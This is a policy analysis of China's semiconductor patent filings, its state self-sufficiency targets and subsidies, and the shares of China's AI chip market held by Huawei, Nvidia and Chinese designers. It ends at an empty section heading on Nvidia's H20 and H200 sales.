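China receives more semiconductor patent applications than the rest of the world combined. In the year to September 2022 it accounted for 37,865 of 69,190 applications, or 55 per cent, against 18,223 for the United States, according to *Semiconductor patents rise by 59% in five years* (2023), a press release from the British law firm Mathys & Squire. The firm's update, *Semiconductor Patent Applications Up 22% Globally To 81,000 A Year* (2025), gives 46,591 for China and 21,269 for the United States in the year to March 2024, which raises China's share to 58 per cent. Patent counts do not measure chip output, however, and Huawei will produce only about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

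### Who filed the 55 per cent

The 55 per cent is almost certainly the share of applications filed at China's patent office, including those from foreign companies. Mathys & Squire describe the 37,865 applications as "Chinese in origin", which would mean that the applicants are based in China, and ITIF repeats both the number and the description. But the database entry in ITIF's notes is a total by filing office, and the law firm's update refers to applications "filed in China".

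Correcting for this makes China's lead over the United States larger. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, publishes the figures needed for a rough correction in WIPO's *Patents highlights*. In 2024 only about one in ten applications at the Chinese office came from abroad. American applicants filed about 270,000 of the 603,000 applications at the US office, or 45 per cent. If the same proportions hold for semiconductors, the domestic filings are

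China: 37,865 × 0.90 ≈ 34,000

United States: 18,223 × 0.45 ≈ 8,200

China's lead grows from twofold to fourfold. The Chinese figure is probably somewhat too high because large foreign chipmakers have more reason than most companies to seek patents in China.

Estimates of China's share vary with the method used. Daum's *Maintaining chip leverage in the future* cites a Korean newspaper and the Korean chamber of commerce, which put China's share of chip patents at 71.7 per cent in 2022, up from 14 per cent in 2003. Semiconductor patents also cover much more than AI chips. For example, WIPO's *PCT Yearly Review 2026* (2026) lists semiconductors as the main field of BOE, a Chinese company that makes display panels.

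### Applications, grants, families and PCT applications

A patent application describes an invention and sets out what the applicant wants the exclusive right to do. The patent office usually publishes it 18 months after filing, whether or not it grants a patent, so an application shows only that someone thought the idea was worth the filing fee.

A grant means an examiner has compared the invention with earlier ones and accepted at least part of it as new and not obvious. The owner can then sue infringers, but only in the country that granted the patent. Grants are better evidence of quality than applications, though they often come years later and some offices are stricter than others.

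A patent family is the set of applications that protect one invention. A company that applies to patent the same invention in China, Japan and the United States has three applications but one family. Counting families therefore gives a better estimate of the number of inventions than counting applications, and the number of patent offices where the owner applied shows how widely it thinks protection is worth paying for.

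A PCT application is a single international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which has 158 member countries. A patent office searches for earlier inventions and gives an opinion. The applicant then usually has until 30 months after the first filing to choose which countries to continue in. The treaty does not grant patents, so each country's office decides for itself whether to grant one.

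The newest WIPO figures cover 9,521 semiconductor PCT applications published in 2025, 6.1 per cent more than in 2024. WIPO doesn't break them down by country, but it publishes a specialisation index, from which one can estimate the numbers. The index is the logarithm of a ratio: the share of semiconductors in a country's PCT applications divided by their share in the world's. It is 0.050 for China, 0.269 for Japan and −0.037 for the United States. Taking the logarithm to base 10, and using each country's share of all PCT applications, gives

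China: 9,521 × 26.7% × 1.122 ≈ 2,850

Japan: 9,521 × 17.4% × 1.858 ≈ 3,080

United States: 9,521 × 19.1% × 0.918 ≈ 1,670

WIPO doesn't state the base of the logarithm. Base 10 fits the other countries' values best, but with natural logarithms China would be ahead of Japan. With either base, China and Japan are well ahead of the United States.

The table compares the main measures. The 2025 total for all fields comes from Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026), and the figures for 2020 and for patents granted in the United States come from ITIF.

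| Measure | Period | China | United States | China's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor applications, by office | Year to March 2024 | 46,591 | 21,269 | 1st |
| Semiconductor PCT applications (estimate) | 2025 | about 2,850 | about 1,670 | 1st or 2nd |
| Semiconductor families in several countries | 2020 | 2,335 | fewer than China | 3rd |
| Semiconductor patents granted by the US office | 2022 | 12 times its 2010 level | more than China | 5th |
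| Applications in all fields, by origin | 2025 | 1.9 million | 489,766 | 1st |
| Patent families in all fields | 2022 | nearly 70% of the world's | 6.8% | 1st |
| Families in all fields with filings abroad | 2020–21 | 12.4% of the world's | 20.6% | 3rd |

China ranks first in semiconductor patent measures that include purely domestic filings. It ranks lower in measures that count only inventions filed internationally, except for PCT applications, which cost much less than a set of foreign patents.

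### ITIF's 11 per cent grant rate

ITIF recognises that many Chinese applications are dubious and looks for evidence that Chinese organisations also receive patents. It reports that the number of Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) semiconductor patents "awarded" to them rose from 122 in 2010 to 3,474 in 2020. The treaty awards no patents, so these are most likely published PCT applications. WIPO counted 8,346 such applications in semiconductors worldwide in 2021. ITIF's 2020 figures for China and Japan add up to 6,153, a plausible share of a total that size.

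ITIF then calculates that 27 per cent of Japan's applications were granted and only 11 per cent of China's. The Japanese figure is 2,679 PCT applications divided by 9,963 ordinary applications. China's 3,474 PCT applications are 11 per cent of about 31,600, which is roughly the number of semiconductor applications the Chinese office published each year at that time. Both rates therefore compare international applications with applications at the home office, and neither measures how many were granted.

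Japanese applicants filed 27 international semiconductor applications for every 100 at home, compared with only 11 for Chinese applicants. Chinese applicants therefore sought protection abroad for a much smaller share of their inventions.

Actual grant rates are far higher. Across all fields in 2023, the US office granted 79 per cent of Chinese applications, a slightly higher rate than for European or Japanese ones, according to Korean patent office figures reported by Asia Economy. In Europe, the rate was 69.7 per cent for Chinese applicants and 65 per cent for Americans. Companies select their better inventions for foreign filing, so these rates are a poor guide to the average Chinese application. The Star's *China dominates global patent race with record filings* (2025) reports that the Chinese office granted more than a million patents in 2024 and received 1.8 million applications. Most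 of those grants were for applications from earlier years, but a true grant rate of 11 per cent would be very hard to reconcile with these totals.

ITIF's figures for patent families filed in several countries have a similar problem. ITIF describes them as grants by the five largest patent offices, but the OECD, which compiles them, counts inventions filed at two or more offices, including at least one of the five. The notes to ITIF's chart also list the patent classes for nuclear physics instead of semiconductors. This is probably a mistake, because the numbers look far too large for nuclear physics, and South Korea's first place, with 3,645 families, is what one would expect for chips. Still, it makes China's third place in 2020 less certain.

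ITIF is still right that Chinese international applications in semiconductors grew almost thirtyfold in ten years, though from a very small base. The 3,474 applications for 2020 exceed the estimate of 2,850 for 2025, so either China's international chip filings have since fallen or the two figures are based on different patent classifications.

### Why filings at home are weak evidence

For many years, Chinese local governments paid applicants to file patents, often regardless of merit. The central government told them to stop paying for applications by mid-2021 and for granted patents by 2025. Semiconductor filings kept growing afterwards, so subsidies can't explain all of them. But companies and universities can have other reasons to file weak applications, such as rankings and quotas.

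China's patent office calls such applications "irregular". It investigated 597,000 of them in 2024, according to *The Patent Race* (2026), a briefing from the business data company WireScreen. That was about a tenth of the 5.8 million filings it received. Those filings include designs and utility models, a simpler kind of right for small improvements, so one can't subtract the 597,000 from the 1.8 million ordinary patent applications. The irregular share among chip patents is unknown.

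According to WIPO, only 6.9 per cent of Chinese patent applications go to foreign offices, the lowest share among the 20 largest countries of origin, and 96.7 per cent of Chinese patent families cover a single office. WIPO attributes this partly to the size of China's home market, but the American market is larger and 46 per cent of American applications go abroad. Filing in several countries is expensive, so owners tend to do it for inventions they expect to be valuable.

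The same pattern appears in radio chips made of gallium nitride. Semiconductor Today's *China comprises majority of new RF GaN patent families in Q2/2026* reports that Chinese applicants had more than 70 of about 110 new patent families in the second quarter of 2026, and sought protection mostly in China.

Citations are another way to judge quality, since later applicants and examiners cite the earlier patents on which an invention builds. The data company LexisNexis combines them with the size of the markets in which a patent applies:

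patent score = technology relevance (from citations) × market coverage (from national income)

The index scores a much-cited patent that is valid only in China lower than an equally cited one that is also valid in the United States and Europe. According to ITIF, the highest-scoring Chinese patent owner in semiconductor manufacturing is Beijing Zhiguangxin, the successor to the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup. Its portfolio grew from seven patents in 2014 to 4,632 in 2023, but it has only 2 per cent of the total score in its field, which Samsung and TSMC dominate. The index is itself biased against Chinese companies that sell only in China, because they have little reason to pay for patents elsewhere, however good their inventions are.

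### Evidence of rising quality

Chinese patent filings abroad have grown quickly from a low level. WIPO counted 123,714 in 2024, 3.6 times as many as ten years earlier. American filings abroad fell by 4.7 per cent that year to 231,536, still nearly twice the Chinese total. China overtook the United States in PCT applications in 2019, and in 2025 it filed 73,718, compared with 52,617 from the United States. Huawei had 7,523 PCT applications published in 2025, the most of any company for the ninth year running.

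Patents granted in the United States are stronger evidence, because Chinese subsidies do not influence American examiners. ITIF reports that Chinese applicants received 12 times as many US semiconductor patents in 2022 as in 2010, but still fewer than American, Japanese, Taiwanese or South Korean applicants. According to WireScreen, Huawei ranked fourth among all companies in 2025, with 3,052 US patents in all fields, behind Samsung, TSMC and Qualcomm. Much of Huawei's portfolio concerns telecommunications, and ITIF counted fewer than 1,500 semiconductor patents in it in 2023.

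Investors also seem to value Chinese patents, at least in artificial intelligence. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, from the Stanford University research centre SCCEI, summarises a study by Fang and colleagues. The study found that AI patents raised companies' stock-market value more than other patents did in both China and the United States. This held even for patents from Chinese state-owned enterprises and universities, which might be expected to file mainly to meet quotas. The study also found that Chinese AI inventors cite American research far more than Americans cite Chinese research, so many of the Chinese patents build on ideas that others had first. These are mostly patents on AI itself, and chip patents may differ.

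### Patents on AI chips

Anaqua (2026), a patent software company, counted AI chip patent applications over five years. Organisations linked to the Chinese government filed 5,387 for accelerators and chips that run trained models. Samsung was second with 1,897. The comparison overstates China's lead because Anaqua combines many universities, national laboratories and state institutes into one group, while Samsung is a single company.

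Anaqua's patent rankings also correspond poorly to what companies sell. Nvidia ranks 15th in chips for running models and seventh in graphics processors, where it has 49 patents with the term in their title and Intel has 188. Anaqua attributes Nvidia's low ranks to its reliance on its CUDA software. Intel doesn't sell high-bandwidth memory but ranks third in patents on it, with 23. Searching by title misses patents that describe the same technology in other words, so the exact numbers mean little. But with Nvidia in 15th place, the ranking clearly doesn't show which companies can supply AI computing power.

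Chinese companies' patent counts also don't match their technical standing. When ITIF examined Biren, it had 249 patents, 21 of them American, and had designed a chip with about the same peak arithmetic speed as Nvidia's H100. SMIC had more than 5,000 patents but was about five years behind TSMC.

### What Huawei's quadruple-patterning patents revealed

Reading a single patent closely can be more informative than counting patents. In March 2024, Bloomberg reported, in an article that ITIF cites, that Huawei and SiCarrier had sought Chinese patents on quadruple patterning, which multiplies printed lines so that a DUV machine can produce very fine patterns. SiCarrier, a state-backed toolmaker in Shenzhen that works closely with Huawei, had received its patent in late 2023 for a way to reach some of the dimensions of a 5 nm chip without EUV.

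The filings showed in 2024 which technique the two companies were exploring to get around the export controls. About 20 months later, Huawei released the Kirin 9030, and SemiAnalysis's teardown suggested that SMIC had used the technique for the chip's finest layers.

A reader of Huawei's patent application couldn't have predicted how good or how plentiful the chips would be. A patent has to explain a method well enough for a skilled engineer to carry it out, but the method doesn't have to be profitable. The application would have read the same whether 20 or 70 per cent of the dies worked, and whether SMIC could process 1,000 wafers a month or 50,000. The 5 nm label would even have misled the reader, since TechInsights places SMIC's process well short of commercial 5 nm. The teardown also doesn't prove that SMIC used the patented methods, because Intel had used quadruple patterning years earlier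 and there are many ways to vary it.

Much of what a foundry knows never appears in a patent. Patenting a manufacturing step discloses it to everyone, and the patent is hard to enforce because a competitor's finished chip may show no trace of how its factory performed the step. Foundries and toolmakers therefore keep many exact temperatures, gas mixtures, timings and corrections secret. Some of this knowledge isn't written down, because engineers learn it by running a machine and finding out why it fails.

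Lithography depends on such know-how more than almost any other step. ASML spent €6 billion over 17 years developing EUV, according to ITIF. Anyone can read ASML's published patents, but China reportedly still needed former ASML engineers for its prototype EUV machine and German lenses for one of its DUV machines. A Chinese company could file thousands of lithography patents and still be unable to polish a mirror or lens to the required precision.

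### Whether export controls changed research

Mathys & Squire suggest that the controls of October 2022 may have encouraged Chinese research. Semiconductor applications in China rose by 42 per cent in the year to March 2024, from 32,840 to 46,591, while those in the United States rose by 9 per cent. The timing of the applications does not support this explanation. The firm published its first set of figures less than five months after the period they covered, so it must count applications by the date of publication, which is usually 18 months after filing. Most of those published in the year to March 2024 were therefore filed between October 2021 and September 2022, before the controls, although some will be more recent because Chinese applicants can ask for earlier publication.

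The 42 per cent increase is also measured from a weak year. Chinese filings had stood at 37,865 in the year to September 2022, and they rose 23 per cent from that level over 18 months, or about 15 per cent a year. Earlier restrictions, such as Huawei's loss of TSMC as a supplier in 2020, may have contributed to this growth, as may state funding and the worldwide boom in AI.

Data on research spending are no clearer about the effect of US restrictions. According to ITIF, the Chinese semiconductor industry spent 7.6 per cent of its sales on research in 2022, down from 8.4 per cent in 2018, even though the United States had cut off Huawei in between. Sales were growing, so total research spending may still have risen. SMIC spent $197.5 million on research in the last quarter of 2022, just after the broad controls began. This was 15 per cent more than a year earlier, but SMIC had already raised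 its spending in the previous quarter.

To isolate the effect of US export controls on Chinese patent filings, a study would have to compare restricted companies with similar unrestricted ones, before and after a restriction. The result could still mislead, because the US government tends to restrict the most capable Chinese companies, whose research might have grown faster anyway. A restricted company may also file more patents because it has to develop replacements for parts it used to buy. Much of that additional research would repeat work that foreign companies had already done.

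*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that ITIF cites, makes a comparison of this kind for American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls didn't target, and together lost about $130 billion in market value. The study didn't measure Chinese patents or research spending. Losing Chinese customers could reduce American chipmakers' research, because they pay for much of it out of sales.

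### Research papers as a predictor

China is at least as strong in scientific papers on chips as it is in patents. CSET counted about 475,000 papers on chip design and manufacturing from 2018 to 2023. Authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 34 per cent of them and authors at American institutions to 15 per cent. Among the most-cited tenth of papers, the Chinese share was 50 per cent and the American share 22 per cent. Unlike its lead in patents, China's lead in papers is larger among the most-cited work.

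An earlier comparison by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cited by ITIF, was less favourable to China. It ranked institutions by h-index (an institution with an h-index of 50 has 50 papers with at least 50 citations each). China had seven of the top 20 institutions in advanced chip design and manufacturing but none of the top five, and the institute judged that the United States led in this field.

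Papers usually describe ideas at an earlier stage than patents do, and many concern technologies that no factory uses. ITIF's examples include a wafer one atom thick from Peking University and a Chinese chip that recognises spoken keywords using less than two microjoules. Either could matter one day, but neither helps Huawei train a language model. Papers may be a reasonable guide to where new materials and transistor types will come from in ten or more years, and to how many trained researchers a country has. Patents can reveal a company's plans a year or two ahead. Wafer output, yield and memory supply are much better predictors of computing power over the next few years.

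TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but its home region, Taipei–Hsinchu, ranks only 40th in the world for Patent Cooperation Treaty applications, with 3,831 in all fields from 2021 to 2025, according to WIPO. Taipei–Hsinchu is Taiwan's main technology region, and Taiwan isn't a member of the treaty.

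## The state's self-sufficiency targets, from Made in China 2025 to 2026

Since 2014 the Chinese government has used targets, state money and rules about what customers may buy to try to raise the share of its chips that China makes itself. The best-known targets are 40 per cent self-sufficiency by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. For chips in general, China missed both by a wide margin. In AI chips, Chinese companies now supply about half of the home market or more, depending on the estimate. That share also rises when foreign suppliers leave, so it can be high even when there is a very large gap in computing power.

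### The targets and the results

The 40 and 70 per cent self-sufficiency targets come from *Made in China 2025*, the industrial plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in 2015. In the official text, they apply to "core basic components" and key basic materials across industry, from space equipment to household appliances, and the passage on chips contains no percentage. ITIF and many others nevertheless quote them as chip targets.

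The State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower set separate chip targets a few months later in its *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015). The committee, led by a vice premier, expected Chinese production to meet 49 per cent of domestic demand in 2020 and 75 per cent in 2030. The government calls the roadmap non-binding, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025), a scorecard written for the US Congress, treats it as semi-official. The scorecard puts the share of demand met in 2020 at 16.6 per cent.

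The 49 per cent and 16.6 per cent figures probably measure different things. The roadmap starts from 41 per cent in 2015, whereas Tiffert, in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, gives 15.1 per cent for 2014. The committee may have added up the sales of designers, foundries and packaging firms, which would count the same chip more than once. By Tiffert's measure, the share rose by less than two percentage points between 2014 and 2021.

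China came closer to its technical goals. A planning document translated in The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025) called for large-scale production at 16/14 nm by 2020, and SMIC has since moved on to 7 nm-class chips. According to the US International Trade Commission, the roadmap projected that China would be one or two generations behind the industry's leaders by 2020. If Hutcheson is right that Chinese firms have stayed two generations behind, they would barely meet that projection.

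### How the self-sufficiency ratio is computed

The usual self-sufficiency ratio divides the value of chips produced in China by the value of chips bought there. The research firm IC Insights, whose annual report TechInsights now publishes, also calculates how much of that production comes from companies headquartered in China. The table uses IC Insights' figures from EMSNow's *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its “Made in China 2025”*, Evertiq and TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025).

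| Year | Chips bought in China ($bn) | Chips made in China ($bn) | Share made in China | Share made by Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 143.4 | 22.7 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| 2021 | 186.5 | 31.2 | 16.7% | 6.6% |
| 2025 (forecast) | 183.0 | 33.6 | 18.4% | 7.5% |

The 7.5 per cent in the last row is an older forecast, from January 2021.

Leaving out foreign-owned factories cuts the ratio by more than half. Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC and others have plants in China, and their output counts as Chinese in the first ratio but not in the second. The first ratio is reasonable for measuring jobs and industrial activity, but the second is better for judging how China would manage under tighter export controls, since Samsung and TSMC would have to follow the American rules in their Chinese plants too. A chip that a Chinese company designed and TSMC made in Taiwan doesn't count as Chinese in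 either ratio.

China also buys more chips than Chinese people and companies use. Factories in China assemble 36 per cent of the world's electronics, according to Tiffert, and many of the chips they buy are then exported inside phones and computers.

Other estimates are much higher. ITIF expected China to reach about 30 per cent by the end of 2025, and *China plan for 80% semiconductor self-sufficiency* (Manners, 2026) gives around 33 per cent for 2024. These figures can't be the same measure as the 18.4 per cent in the table, and may include chips that Chinese firms design and have made abroad. Even the highest is less than half the 70 per cent target.

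Counting chips instead of their value makes China look far more self-sufficient. China imported 417.57 billion chips worth $312 billion in 2018, according to CDRinfo's *China's Plan to Achieve Chip Self-Sufficiency*, or about 75 cents each. Chinese factories made 42.8 billion chips in December 2024 alone, as Project Blue's *China's integrated circuit production reaches a historic high* reports. At that pace they would make 514 billion a year:

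514 / (514 + 418) = 55 per cent

This ratio by units is rough, because it mixes two years and ignores exports. It is three times the ratio by value because the chips China makes are cheap. Dividing the $33.6 billion in the table by 514 billion chips gives about 7 cents each, a tenth of the price of the average import. A ratio by units is almost useless for AI chips, because it counts a $40,000 Nvidia B300 the same as the controller in a washing machine, although the B300 costs as much as 50,000 average imports.

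### How the money works

The State Council's 2014 guidelines for the chip industry started the current phase of support. They called for $150 billion of investment and an end to China's trade deficit in chips by 2030, according to ITIF. They also proposed tax relief, the recruitment of engineers from abroad, and a national investment fund, known in the industry as the Big Fund. The fund, which mostly buys shares in chip companies, raised 138.7 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in 2014. A second fund raised 200 billion yuan in 2019, and a third raised 344 billion in 2024.

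Provinces and cities added funds, along with cheap land, electricity and loans. Tiffert puts national and local state-linked chip funds at $73 billion in total, and thinks cheap loans may exceed another $50 billion. Shanghai alone set aside $50 billion of financing in 2021. By then, the state owned or controlled 43 per cent of the industry's registered capital.

A state can subsidise a company by buying its shares and accepting a lower return than a private investor would. Suppose a state fund puts 10 billion yuan into a foundry that earns 2 per cent a year, when a private investor would want perhaps 10 per cent for the risk. The state then gives up 8 per cent, or 800 million yuan a year. Economists call this below-market equity. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, included it when it estimated state support for large chipmakers between 2014 and 2018. Tiffert reports that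 the estimated support equalled 40 per cent of revenue at SMIC, 30 per cent at Tsinghua Unigroup and 22 per cent at Hua Hong, compared with about 3 per cent at TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

These results depend on the return that a private investor would have demanded, which nobody can observe. A young company may also earn little for years and still be a good investment. But only a very large error could explain a tenfold difference.

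According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, China's state-led investment had passed $150 billion by 2024, about three times what the US CHIPS and Science Act set aside for chipmaking. The money greatly expanded manufacturing capacity. Between 2015 and 2023, China's share of the world's capacity for logic chips of 28 nm and above rose from 19 to 33 per cent. These chips are used in cars and appliances. The equipment to make them is easier to obtain than the equipment for more advanced chips, and subsidised factories can compete on price.

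The subsidies also helped foreign companies, which is one reason the two ratios in the table are so far apart. Tiffert writes that local officials who wanted a safe return often preferred Intel, Samsung or TSMC to an unproven Chinese firm. Private investors largely avoided factories, so the state had to pay for most of the manufacturing. In 2020, 67.2 per cent of venture capital deals in Chinese chips went to design firms and 1.7 per cent to manufacturing. Designers could use American software and Taiwanese foundries, so they had little reason to wait for Chinese ones.

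### Failed projects and low research spending

The large amount of public money attracted people who knew nothing about chips. About 58,000 companies registered as chip-related businesses in the first ten months of 2020, and many of them came from unrelated trades.

The most notorious failure is Wuhan Hongxin. In 2018 the city of Wuhan broke ground on a factory that was meant to make 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and another 30,000 at 14 nm, at a planned cost of $18.5 billion. The company hired a former chief operating officer of TSMC and more than 100 of TSMC's engineers. It had received over $2 billion by the end of 2019 and collapsed the next year without completing a building. Tiffert reports that one co-founder had used a false identity and had only been to elementary school. At least five other large chip ventures failed between 2019 and 2021.

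Tsinghua Unigroup had real businesses, including a stake in the memory maker YMTC, but it grew by borrowing. It tried to invest $47 billion in Western companies within five years, defaulted with about $30 billion of debt, and filed for bankruptcy in 2021. In the summer of 2022, the government arrested or investigated several people who had run its chip policy, including a former president of the Big Fund, a former head of the company that manages the fund, and Tsinghua Unigroup's former chairman.

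These losses were large, but SMIC, YMTC and CXMT all grew out of the same system. A government that backs many risky projects has to expect some to fail. Wuhan Hongxin is harder to excuse, because a basic check of the founders would have exposed it.

Low research spending may have done more lasting damage. According to Tiffert, the Chinese industry spent 6.8 per cent of sales on research in 2020, compared with 17.1 per cent for European companies and 12.9 per cent for Japanese ones; by 2022 the Chinese share had risen to 7.6 per cent, against 18.8 per cent in the United States. State owners of foundries cared more about output than about training staff, and 17 per cent of SMIC's employees left in 2020. Tiffert thinks an industry run this way can dominate older chips but can't lead in new ones. AI chips need the newest processes SMIC can manage, so building capacity helps them least.

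### Telling customers what to buy

Funding producers doesn't help much if customers prefer foreign products, so the government also pressures buyers. It usually does this through private instructions, so most of these rules are known only from press reports.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a confidential 2022 order, Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. It also reported that the industry ministry had told the large telecom carriers to remove foreign processors from their networks by the same year. These orders mainly concern office software and general-purpose processors. In November 2025, Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding may use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders. Private companies have more freedom, but they need approval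 to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026).

Chipmakers face a similar rule for their equipment. Van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, cites reports that at least half of the equipment for new production must be Chinese. Reuters described the rule in December 2025 and said officials make exceptions for advanced production lines if no suitable Chinese tool exists. This exception matters for AI chips because they are made on advanced lines.

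| Tools | Period | Chinese share of the home market |
|---|---|---|
| All | Third quarter of 2024 | 16% |
| All, according to the industry association | 2024 | 25% |
| All, according to the industry association | 2025 | 35% |
| For 20–14 nm processes | 2023 | 9.6% |
| For removing photoresist and cleaning wafers | Late 2025 | about 50% |

The first and fourth figures come from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the second and third from the China Semiconductor Industry Association via van Gerven, and the last from analysts cited by Reuters. The two figures for 2024 differ too much to measure the same thing, so only the association's series shows a trend. Its rise of ten percentage points in one year is fast, but the roadmap's target was 50 per cent by 2020.

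Export controls deserve part of the credit, because they took away some of the better foreign tools that Chinese chipmakers had preferred, as Tiffert notes.

An average across all tools hides the weakest step. A factory needs every kind of machine, so a line with Chinese equipment for every step except lithography still can't make a chip without ASML. Replacing another foreign cleaning tool elsewhere raises the average but doesn't reduce that dependence.

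### The plan for 2026 to 2030

The government hasn't repeated the old percentages. The Communist Party's recommendations for the new five-year plan, published in October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. The plan itself makes semiconductors a strategic priority, according to Chinascope's *China Targets Raising Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency to 80 Percent*.

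Thirteen industry executives, among them the chairmen of YMTC and the toolmaker Naura, proposed the 80 per cent in that headline as a goal for 2030. It is not a state target. They also want a tested 7 nm production line that uses only Chinese equipment by then. The ratio would have to rise by almost eight percentage points a year from the 33 per cent that Manners gives for 2024. On the IC Insights measure, the share of chips made in China rose by about half a point a year between 2020 and 2025.

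Jimmy Goodrich of RAND thinks true self-sufficiency would require at least another $1 trillion of investment, according to ITIF. In the CSIS commentary *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts*, Kennedy sees recent progress in materials, older chips, packaging and even AI chips, but considers complete self-reliance highly unlikely. For AI, the all-Chinese 7 nm line would be more useful than raising the overall ratio to 80 per cent.

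### Who supplies China's AI chips

Chinese companies have gained much more ground in AI chips than in chips overall. The estimates vary with what they count.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Foreign share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Accelerator cards | 2025 | 59% | 41% |
| IDC | Accelerators for data centres | First half of 2026 | at least 34% | at least 47% |
| TrendForce | AI servers | 2025 | 34% | 66% |
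| TrendForce | AI servers (forecast) | 2026 | 21% | 79% |

IDC, a market research firm, put Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market at 34 per cent in the first half of 2026 and the combined share of the five largest Chinese suppliers at 47 per cent, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* and 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The remaining 19 per cent belongs to smaller Chinese firms and any other foreign ones. The TrendForce figures come from Deng, and their Chinese share includes chips that internet companies design for themselves. Nvidia nevertheless remains ahead in training the most advanced models, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

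TrendForce's and IDC's figures for 2025 differ by 25 points, much more than either firm's figures change from one year to the next. Trends are therefore only meaningful within one firm's series, though both series move in the same direction.

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese supplier. IDC counts 812,000 of its chips in 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000. Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, came second among Chinese firms with 256,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped 116,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

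### Huawei's claim to outsell Nvidia

In September 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Xu based the claim on Huawei's own data and admitted that Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

IDC's figures contradict the claim for the first half of 2026, when Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China and Huawei 572,000. But the gap was narrowing quickly. Nvidia's shipments were 44 per cent lower than a year earlier, which implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025 and 1 million in the second. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to about 500,000 over the same two periods. The claim may well have been true by the time Xu made it, though no independent figures for those months confirm it.

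Unit sales don't show who supplied more computing power either. At Epoch AI's average of 0.59 H100e per Huawei chip, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 340,000 H100e. If Nvidia had sold only H200s, which compute as fast as the H100, it would have supplied twice as much as Huawei. If it had sold only the much weaker H20, Huawei would have supplied far more. IDC doesn't break down Nvidia's sales by model or say whether they include its most advanced chips, according to 凤凰网. Nvidia reported only small deliveries of the H200.

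### Fast growth from a small base

The smaller Chinese designers are growing fast and have raised money from investors. Cambricon has been listed in Shanghai since 2020, and its revenue in the first half of 2025 was 2.88 billion yuan, about 44 times as much as a year earlier. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Moore Threads' revenue rose 147 per cent to 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and its net loss fell by 96 per cent, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, 2026). Biren's revenue in the same period was $183.9 million (Hart, *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, 2026).

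Together, the two companies took in about $441 million in six months, enough to buy about 11,000 of Nvidia's B300s at $40,000 each. Nvidia makes about 16,000 AI chips a day, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 5.9 million for 2026.

Revenue can also grow faster than output, as it does when designers raise their prices during a memory shortage. Customers who can't buy Nvidia's chips will pay more for the chips they can get.

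### A high share of a small supply

A company's market share can rise because it sells more or because its competitors sell less, and IDC's figures show both. The Chinese market in the first half of 2026 was about 2 million accelerators (678,000 / 0.34), the same rate as in 2025. If Nvidia had shipped as many as it did a year earlier without affecting other companies' sales, the market would have been 2.5 million and Huawei's share would have been 23 per cent instead of 28. Five points of Huawei's share therefore came from Nvidia's decline, which added no computing power to China.

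Estimates of Chinese companies' market share depend even more on which market is measured than on which research firm measures it. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025, but to have only about 13 per cent of the world market. Their share is even smaller when measured by computing power.

| Market in 2026 | Chinese companies' share |
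|---|---|
| AI servers in China | 79% |
| High-end AI accelerators worldwide | about 13% |
| Computing power of new Chinese and leading American AI chips | about 3% |

The last row sets China's estimated output of 1.1 million H100e against about 40 million from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

China could reach 100 per cent self-sufficiency in AI chips tomorrow by banning all foreign ones. Its companies would then have less computing power, because SMIC and CXMT couldn't make up the difference. If Chinese output later doubled, the share would still be 100 per cent, so the share becomes a less useful measure of progress as it approaches that limit.

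A protected market can help Chinese firms catch up by giving them income for research, but more slowly than one might expect from their revenue. When wafers and memory are scarce, a chip designer with more money can outbid its Chinese rivals for them, but the country's total chip output rises only once SMIC and CXMT expand or improve their yields.

According to ServerNews, Xu instead defends self-sufficiency by arguing that the supply of Chinese chips is guaranteed, while conceding that they are slower than imported ones. A guaranteed supply can justify buying slower chips for a government that expects further export controls. But Huawei's supply is not yet fully secure, because more than two-fifths of the computing power it is expected to produce in 2026 still depends on foreign memory.

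## The sale of Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China

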